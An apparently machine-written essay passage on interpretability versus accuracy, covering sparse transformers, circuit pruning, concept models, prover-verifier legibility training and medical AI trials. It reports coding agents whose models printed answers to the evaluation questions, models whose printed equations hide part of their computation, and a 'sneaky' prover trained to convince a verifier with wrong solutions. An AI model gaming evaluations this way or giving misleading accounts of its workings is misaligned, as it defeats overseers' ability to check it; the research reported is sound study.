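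Symbolic regression shows directly that simplicity can limit performance. It did exceptionally well on small data sets but less well relative to other methods as the data sets grew, and giving it more time did not help. Its formulas stayed very short however many cases it had, so Billa and colleagues suspect that its strong preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. One would expect this if simple models had been keeping up because more complex models had too little data to outperform them.

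Billa and colleagues count all 16 methods as interpretable, so their results show how much performance varies among interpretable models, but not how far the best of them falls short of a black box. They also count the boosting machines as interpretable because of their form, without having anyone try to follow one.

### Models that print one equation and use another

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, included black boxes and gave every model a score for readability. Their reader was GPT-4o, a language model. It saw only the text that a model prints to describe itself and had to answer questions about the model's behaviour. One model printed this equation:

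y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

In one question, the reader had to give the output when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97. Other questions were about which input matters most, how the output changes when an input changes, or what input would produce a given output. GPT-4o answered three of four sample questions about this equation correctly. It failed the one that required working backwards from an output, although the equation contains everything needed to answer it.

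Singh and colleagues had coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, invent new kinds of model. An agent wrote a model, saw how well it predicted and how many questions about it GPT-4o answered correctly, and tried again. The agents worked with 65 regression data sets and 43 questions, and the researchers held back another 157 questions for the final scores. This was sensible, because some of the new models printed the answers to the 43 questions in their descriptions and did much worse on the questions the agents had not seen.

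To compare predictions, Singh and colleagues ranked 16 existing models and 467 new ones on each data set. They then divided each model's average rank by the number of models, so a lower score means better predictions.

| Model | Prediction rank | Questions passed | Predicts with what it prints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (existing) | 0.16 | 17% | No |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% | No |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% | No |
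| SparseSignedBasisPursuit (new) | 0.48 | 76% | Yes, as described |
| Plain linear regression (existing) | 0.60 to 0.82 | 69% | Yes |

The existing models showed a clear trade-off between readability and performance. TabPFN, a large neural network for tables of data, predicted best but was among the hardest to read, while linear regression was the easiest to read but predicted much worse. TabPFN's lead is some evidence against Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems because they can't. But ranks don't show how large a lead is. When hundreds of models have nearly the same error, a tiny improvement can move one up a hundred places.

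HingeEBM predicted almost as well as TabPFN, and GPT-4o correctly answered more than four times as many questions about it, so it seems to avoid the trade-off. However, HingeEBM prints only a simplified version of the first of its two prediction stages. If the first stage leaves enough of the variation unexplained, an explainable boosting machine corrects the result, but the printed text omits this correction.

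Singh and colleagues give an example in which the output rises by 1.5 for each unit of x₂ above zero but by only 0.3 for each unit below. HingeEBM prints this:

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

If x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the printed equation gives about −3.2, while the true pattern gives −0.6. The hidden stage captures the change in slope, so the model's actual prediction should be much closer to −0.6. A reader who applied the equation correctly would be badly wrong about the model. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a simpler method.

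The questions can detect some of this, because many of them compare GPT-4o's answer with the model's real output. But Singh and colleagues measured readability on artificial data with known patterns and prediction on the 65 real data sets. If the artificial data follow a straight line, the second stage may have nothing to correct, so the printed equation is accurate. On real data, the second stage can contribute much of the prediction. HingeEBM can therefore get its readability score from the artificial data and its prediction rank from the real data, without being both readable and accurate on the same data.

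Singh and colleagues summarise ten of the new models. Of the five that predicted best, four use hidden forests, boosted trees or similar models for at least part of their predictions. The fifth is described as a simple model trained to imitate forests and boosted trees, with some blending, so it is unclear whether it also uses hidden models to predict. The best-ranked model with no hidden part in its description is SparseSignedBasisPursuit, which adds up a small number of terms, such as squares and products of the inputs. It beat linear regression on both measures, which is progress, but a wide gap remains between the best openly readable model and TabPFN.

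The readability scores depend on the reader too. GPT-5.4, a newer language model, more often declined to answer when the text didn't contain the information. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM passed 50% of questions and TabPFN almost none, so some of TabPFN's 17% with GPT-4o was probably guesswork. The explainable boosting machine, which led the comparison by Billa and colleagues, passed only 49% even with GPT-4o, because its printed description grows long. People usually look at its curves as graphs, which might suit them much better than a long text suits a language model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their scores reflect what people can follow, and a machine reader's success is only weak evidence of that.

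### Measuring the trade-off on people

Recent experiments on people hold performance fixed, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of a model's form. The wine and mushroom experiment compared explanations of the same network, and the bike-demand experiment compared a visible model with a black box. Neither experiment could show how much accuracy a developer would have to give up for a model that people understand better, because that requires testing people on models that differ in accuracy.

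The bank has done this on a very small scale. Its ensemble is slightly more accurate than its scorecard, but the reader who studied both did better than guessing only when predicting the scorecard's decisions. Each model is better on one measure, so both are on the frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other.

That frontier includes only models the bank has already built. If someone found a list of five rules that was right about 89% of applicants, and readers predicted its decisions as well as the scorecard's, neither of the bank's models would still be on the frontier. Such a list could exist despite the subset argument, but the near-optimal set doesn't guarantee it, so the bank would have to search for one and then test it on its loan officers.

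## The trade-off in neural networks and in written solutions

A bank might find a good five-rule list because its loan records are already a table with meaningful columns. Nobody expects a short rule list to be enough for writing computer code or recognising a chair in a photograph. A developer who wants an intelligible model for these tasks has to make the network easier to follow, and several recent experiments have tested how much this reduces performance.

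### Why ordinary networks resist reading

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on an output called its activation. In an ordinary, or dense, network almost no weight is zero, so a unit typically receives input from every unit in the layer before. Two neighbouring layers of 2,000 units each have four million connections between them.

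Besides having many connections, dense networks are hard to understand because most of their units, unlike the named inputs to the bank's scorecard, respond to several unrelated things. If a unit is active on quotation marks, names of months and the ends of paragraphs, its activation doesn't reveal which of these is present. One proposed cause is superposition. A network that represents more concepts than it has units may spread each concept over many units, so that each unit serves many concepts. On this hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger one in which the concepts are separate and most of the connections are missing.

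### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a network of the second kind directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, ignoring signs, and set the others to zero. If two weights could stay in a group of 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two became zero. They started with a dense network and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. A unit with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with hundreds of others, so the limit discourages superposition.

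To test whether the result was easier to follow, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to each differently.

For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. They counted its nodes, which are single units or single channels through which units read and write, and its edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect nodes. A separate training procedure left the weights unchanged and learned which nodes to keep. It froze the other nodes at their average activation, so they no longer carried information about the particular input. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 on the task. Loss here is −ln p, where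 p is the probability that the model gives to the right continuation, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to about 86%.

The intelligibility score was the geometric mean of the number of edges in each task's circuit. A geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, it is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505. The performance score was the model's loss on ordinary Python code. Lower scores are better for both intelligibility and performance.

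### Smaller circuits and their price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges.

When the total number of weights, including zeros, was held fixed, making the network sparser shrank its circuits but also made it worse at predicting code. The subset argument had left open whether there would be such a gap. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and improved the predictions, probably because the connections were spread over more units. At any given size, a developer still had to choose between smaller circuits and better predictions.

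The comparison at equal loss leaves out computing. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply numbers in solid blocks, and scattered nonzero weights fit poorly into blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for such blocks performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A company with a fixed budget would therefore have to compare the sparse model with a dense model given 100 times as much computing as the one in the equal-loss comparison, and the sparse model would then perform much worse.

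Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in Gemma-3-27B. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes the difficulty of scaling and the need for far more computing power as current limits.

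### Two circuits step by step

A circuit with few edges could still be baffling, and Gao and colleagues call size only a proxy for intelligibility. They therefore spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The one for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
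2. In a later layer, an attention head, a part that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second unit's signal from there to the end of the text.
4. A positive signal makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

Anyone can work through the circuit by hand, and each part has a meaning, so it is both simulatable and decomposable in Lipton's terms. But its two units and the channels of its attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses nine. In ordinary code, some of the nodes also respond to other things. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains how the model closes strings in this task, but acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

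The second circuit closes a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. Another signals for two closing brackets if that average is above a threshold.

Someone who knows this can work out how to fool the model. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other symbol as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten symbols averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 symbols without gaining an opening bracket, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should close it with a single bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

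Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. The full model failed on long lists, as the circuit did, and so did dense models of similar capability. A test on short lists would not have revealed this failure. As with the asthma rule, people who read the model found a fault that its score did not show.

This is a counterfactual test of comprehension, and the researchers passed it. But they had built the model and spent a day on the circuit, and no outside reader took the test. The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They only partly explain the circuit that tracks a variable's type.

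### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

The pruning procedure is the weakest part of this evidence. A 2026 replication trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

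The replication then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This circuit was at least larger than the one for the ordinary version of the task, which needed about ten nodes.

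Such circuits can exist because choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and a search through that many combinations can find one that does something the full network never does. Freezing a node also stops it from cancelling out any effects of other nodes.

Even on a sensible task, pruning can find the wrong method. In the sentence "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. But the two names differed in gender in every sentence used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. With two men's names, the first method gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right about 81% of the time on sentences with two names of the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting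 points, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits got almost all of these sentences wrong. Some units also changed meaning after pruning. One detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

These results show that a small circuit can do a task with low loss and still be unfaithful, meaning that the model does the task in a different way. They don't refute sparse training, and the replication supports the claim that it usually makes circuits smaller. The evidence for the bracket circuit also largely stands, because Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's prediction about long lists on the full model. They also found that performance collapsed when they removed the circuits for their tasks and left everything else in place.

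The replication's procedure was also more permissive in that it froze discarded nodes at zero instead of at their average, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. When discarded nodes were frozen at their average, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues report that their own circuits fail a stricter test, in which any two activations that the explanation treats as equivalent must be interchangeable.

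The 16-fold difference is harder to judge. The dense and sparse circuits came from the same pruning procedure, so some of its flaws may cancel out in the ratio. The comparison needs to be repeated with a more faithful procedure, which would probably make both kinds of circuit larger, but not necessarily by the same factor.

### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when single nonzero weights matter, without pruning the model for a task. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. One weight in the OpenAI model mattered at the words "import" and "from", which Python uses to load other programs.

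They checked each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then by doing the reverse. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the increase down to 1, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else brings the increase down only to 9, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of two numbers:

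score = min(share recovered where the rule applies, 1 − share recovered elsewhere)

In this example both are 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. Because descriptions of features can score well on one sample of text and badly on another, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested every rule on ten more samples. They compared the OpenAI model with a sparse and a dense model from the replication and with Pythia-70m, another dense model.

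| Model | Interpretable on the original text | On one fresh sample | Reliably, on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from the replication give the fairest comparison because they have the same design and learned from the same stories. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, which leaves about 2,000 active weights in every 100,000. Roughly 190 of those have a reliable description and 1,800 don't. In the dense model, about 1,500 of every 100,000 weights would have a reliable description and 98,500 wouldn't. The sparse model has far fewer unexplained weights, but they still make up about nine tenths of its active weights.

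Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation. Their count includes weights of zero, which is misleading because those need no explanation and the difficulty lies in explaining the others. The percentages also depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, and an earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, put them at 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The four models ranked in the same order in every check, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the percentages.

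The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what effect it has, as the researchers acknowledge. At the bank, this would be like knowing that a rule affects applicants with large debts but not whether it counts for or against them. Even if every weight had such a description, a person couldn't predict the model's output from the descriptions alone.

### Deleting weights after training

Training a sparse network takes so much compute that it would be convenient to train a dense one and delete most of its weights afterwards. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this on networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights, retrained the rest to recover some of the lost accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes.

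The circuits of the pruned networks contained about three and nine times fewer weights than those of the original, but only because the deletions had removed weights everywhere. Measured in nodes, the circuits were no smaller, at 15.6 to 15.9% of the network compared with 15.0% before. In the networks that lost 90% of their weights, accuracy on the photographs fell from 83.7% to about 62%, yet users would have had no fewer parts to follow.

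Circuit sizes depend on how one extracts the circuits, so the small rise from 15.0% is not evidence that pruning makes circuits larger. Showing the images sorted by class instead of shuffled increased the gap for one network from about 1.5 points to 6.1 on a subset of classes, while another choice could make the pruned circuits look smaller than the original's. The circuits contained what each class depended on. After Zhang pruned a network without retraining it, its accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%, and restoring the deleted weights inside the original alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

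Zhang's finding raises a doubt about the OpenAI result, because Gao and colleagues counted edges, and a sparse network has fewer edges per node whether or not its decisions are simpler. But the replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two of its three tasks, so the advantage of sparse training probably isn't just a result of counting edges. Zhang suggests that a network trained under a limit on connections organises its computation around the connections it has, whereas deleting connections after training leaves a computation learned without the limit. This is plausible, but Zhang didn't test it by training a sparse vision network from scratch.

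Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, propose a third route that keeps the trained network and rewrites its weights. They replace a dense table of weights, W, with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

This creates a new set of units between the two tables. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections and units than those from other methods that reproduced the original model equally well. The method has been tried on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, far larger than sparse training has reached.

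This is the most promising way to avoid the trade-off, because the developer keeps nearly all of the dense model's performance. However, Yan and colleagues replaced only one table of weights in Qwen3.5-27B. They replaced all 48 tables in the main layers only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. They also ranked units by their estimated contribution to a task and kept the highest-ranked, instead of searching freely for a combination that worked. This makes invented circuits less likely, though a test on a nonsense task, like the one in the replication, would be a good check.

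### Predictions through named concepts

Developers can choose a network's concepts in advance instead of looking for them in the finished network. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network turns the input into scores for a list of named concepts, and a second part makes the prediction from those scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a model that grades the severity of knee disease from an X-ray. The model first scores signs that doctors look for, such as the space in the joint and bony growths on the thigh bone. A doctor who sees that it has misjudged the joint space can correct that score, and the model then recalculates the grade.

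Training balances two errors:

total error = error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

A high λ makes each score closely match the concept it is named after. Useful information that isn't on the list is then harder to use in the prediction, so the grade may be less accurate. With a low λ, the scores can end up measuring something other than what their names mean. Labeling every concept in the training images is also expensive, although developers now use language models for some of this work.

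The names can mislead even when the concept scores look accurate. Sinha and Zhang describe concept leakage, in which scores carry information unrelated to their names. For instance, small differences in the joint space score might also encode the patient's age, which the second part of the network could use. In one experiment they cite, researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still gave scores for it.

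One remedy for leakage adds a side channel from the image straight to the prediction. The concept scores no longer have to carry extra information, but two X-rays with identical scores can now receive different grades. This violates Barbiero and colleagues' requirement that the shared concepts determine the output. The scores account for only part of the prediction, as HingeEBM's printed equation did. None of the ten designs that Sinha and Zhang compare has all six properties they look for, which include freedom from leakage and resistance to small changes in the input.

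### Solutions that are right but hard to check

Most users of a language model read what it writes and never look at its units or weights. Its writing can also become harder to follow as performance improves. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded them only for correct final answers. The models became very accurate, but their written solutions grew longer, started to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later in training became largely unintelligible.

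To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct. The judges had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers dropped four people whose judgements were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct, but they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors.

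The judges saw about as many correct solutions as incorrect ones, so guessing would give 50%. If their errors rose from 20 in 100 to nearly 40, they would have gone from closing 60% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score to closing just over 20%. The decline was also steepest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader has most reason to check.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for both qualities, in repeated rounds:

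1. They trained a much smaller language model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the large model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material and started again.

The sneaky role forces the verifier to look for real mistakes, since otherwise the prover could convince it with a confident style. By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model. The prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

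The experiment supports the use of machine readers better than the StrategyQA comparison did, because the researchers used a machine during training and then tested the result on people. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected their scores.

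The size of the tax is also uncertain. Forty-five seconds is very little time to judge a long solution, so some of the judges' errors may be due more to length than to confusing writing. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of fairly easy problems. They also point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

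They suspect that the tax arose partly because the prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and explain it. A person might solve a problem in messy notes and then write a clean proof, so that explaining the solution doesn't make it harder to find. Kim and Lee (2026) apply this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train one model only to find correct solutions, then leave it unchanged and train a second model, a translator, to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

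Having one model solve a problem and another translate the solution for readers could reduce the legibility tax, but it changes what a reader can learn. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify a solution, from an account of how the model reached it. The translator's proof may convince a student that an answer is right without including any of the steps the first model took to find it. An engineer who wants to know why the first model keeps failing on problems about percentages would have to go back to its messy notes.

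## When comprehension is worth a loss of performance

A bank or a hospital may search thoroughly for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand, and still find that nobody can understand its most accurate model. It then has to decide how many extra mistakes it would accept in exchange for a model that people can understand.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They gave aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies moods. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the chest muscles as well as the breast, because they thought taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials later showed women lived just as long after smaller operations.

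Some writers conclude that doctors should treat a model like a drug and use it if good trials show that it helps patients. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is readable leads to avoidable deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

The best example for the argument is a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The program, Transpara, is a neural network, as *AI software as a third reader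 in breast cancer screening* notes, so a radiologist could not follow its steps.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such trials.

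For every 1,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 1.55 before the next screening was due. Screening with AI therefore detected 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% of the cancers. Without AI, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76. AI helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer were diagnosed before the next one, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms in that time. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of these later diagnoses by more than 20%, and they succeeded.

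Nobody had to understand the network's steps to establish these results. But at least one radiologist read each mammogram and could check the marked areas against their knowledge. The trial therefore supports using an opaque model alongside experts, but it didn't test the network on its own or compare it with a readable model.

### What a trial can miss

A trial provides evidence only about the conditions it tested. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish researchers used version 1.7.0 of the program. A later version might do better or worse. Results also depend on how a clinic organises the work. The Swedish method found 29% more cancers than standard reading. In a second trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists and cancer detection rose by 4%. In a Korean study with one radiologist per mammogram, detection rose by 13.8%.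 The review calculates an average for the three but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

This is a good reason to run more trials, but only a modest reason to prefer readable models, which can also fail at a second hospital. Comprehension does help people predict failures under untested conditions. For example, the OpenAI researchers worked out from a circuit that long lists would cause their model to make mistakes, then confirmed it.

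The measured goal may also be the wrong one, as it was for the pneumonia patients with asthma. This is a strong objection to relying on a score from past records, but a weaker one to relying on a randomised trial, which measures what happens to patients when doctors use the model. A trial that sent asthmatics home could have revealed the danger, but some of them might have died. Reading the model revealed it without harming anyone.

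Sometimes, however, there are better ways to find a wrong goal than reading the model. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) cites research by Obermeyer and colleagues on racial bias in an algorithm that predicted patients' health care needs. Its developers had trained it to predict costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Researchers could detect the bias by comparing the predictions with patients' health, without following the algorithm's steps.

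A developer can also train a readable model to look for problems in the data, then use a more accurate one for the decisions. This avoids the loss of performance, but the more accurate model may have faults that the readable one doesn't reveal. The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural networks for that reason.

Some people are entitled to reasons for a decision, however well the model behind it performs. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, cites this rule as one source of the demand for explanations. The duty concerns the reasons for one decision, so the lender might be able to meet it with the ensemble if software can reliably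 identify the factors that counted against an applicant. If software can't do that, the lender can't use the ensemble to refuse people, even if it is more accurate.

Lenders may prefer not to know why an AI system predicts that a borrower will default. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as lenders and could use such predictions. When explanations revealed that the system penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Comprehension would have benefited the borrowers rather than the lenders, so lenders' self-interest cannot be relied on to ensure that anyone examines how the system makes its predictions.

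### Who needs to understand what

How much performance a bank has to give up depends on who needs to understand its model. Zhou and Danks argue that an engineer repairing the model has to follow its inner steps, while an applicant refused a loan only has to know what to change. Users such as loan officers fall in between.

A loan officer needs to know what a model's output is for and when she can rely on it. If the bank built its model for car loans, for instance, she shouldn't use it for mortgages. Zhou and Danks think developers can provide most of this information with little effort from their design documents, if they have tested the system properly. They consider this knowledge a better basis for trust than a good record alone, because someone who knows only the record can't tell whether a new case is the kind the model handles well.

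Only the engineer's goals would require the bank to choose a model with a simple form. People can move between groups, as when a loan officer starts adjusting the rules and so takes on an engineer's goals and needs to know more than before.

Zhou and Danks tie intelligibility to people's goals, and they accept the surprising consequence that a false statement can make a system more intelligible. Their main examples are simplifications that leave out irrelevant details. An officer might do well believing that the ensemble uses only income and debts, as long as she never meets an applicant for whom something else is decisive. But she can't tell when she has met one. Such a simplification also wouldn't satisfy the American credit rule, which requires accuracy.

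Broniatowski draws a related distinction between an explanation, which is a description of the mechanism behind an output, and an interpretation, which is a statement of what the output means for someone's purpose. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation may be that its computer has detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

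In his medical example of what can go wrong, a program calculates a 5 to 10% chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation lists the symptoms, their weights and the resulting sum. The interpretation is that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm others by encouraging resistance.

Most patients would find the interpretation more useful, and a hospital could use a black-box model to provide it. But the interpretation contains judgements that the number doesn't. Broniatowski's version describes the likelihood of benefit as "virtually nil", although 50 to 100 of every 1,000 such patients would have a bacterial infection. A patient who is especially vulnerable to infection might reasonably want the drug, and Broniatowski agrees that an expert doctor might prescribe it. An interpretation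 therefore works best if the reader can also see the figure it is based on.

### What explanations add to joint decisions

Explanations meant to help people understand a model do not necessarily improve the decisions they make with it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this shortfall, which was 0.25 with them and 0.21 without them.

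The result depended much more on whether people or AI were better at the task alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of AI by 0.54 when AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, loan officers who judge applicants less well than the ensemble would probably make its decisions worse by intervening.

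These averages show the effect of displaying an explanation, which may be very different from the effect of understanding a model. The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same studies and found that a typical one had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together did 0.30 better than the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse.

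The positive result is uncertain, because it comes from only 24 measurements and its likely range includes zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. The result does fit the assembly-line experiment, in which people saw the outcome of every choice and so learned when Marvin was wrong. Loan officers have less opportunity to learn this way, because they wait months or years to find out whether a borrower repays and never find out whether a refused applicant would have.

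A newer analysis, Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, isolates the effect of explanations by comparing people who received AI advice with and without them. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person who had them did better than about 54% of those who didn't. The gain was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Explanations therefore seem to help very little with such decisions. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, so explanations could still improve comprehension.

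Hatherley and colleagues argue that designers have a reason to build readable models because doctors may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. This argument doesn't depend on readability improving doctors' judgement. Suppose doctors alone are right for 80% of patients, a black box is right for 92%, and a readable model is right for 90%. If doctors follow the black box for half of their patients, chosen at random, they will be right for 86% overall. If they prefer the readable model and follow it for a random four fifths, they will be right for 88%.

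This argument is sound if doctors follow readable models more often, but that needs to be tested for each system. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a simple formula followed it no more closely than others followed a black box.

### What the public prefers

Most people want AI systems to be interpretable, but they usually want accuracy more. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,475 people without AI expertise about a range of uses for AI. Respondents rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when interpretability came at the expense of accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same kinds of cases.

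Accuracy also outweighed every other feature of medical AI in a survey reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). People were 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that involved AI if a clinician was present, so many patients may be content to let someone else check the AI.

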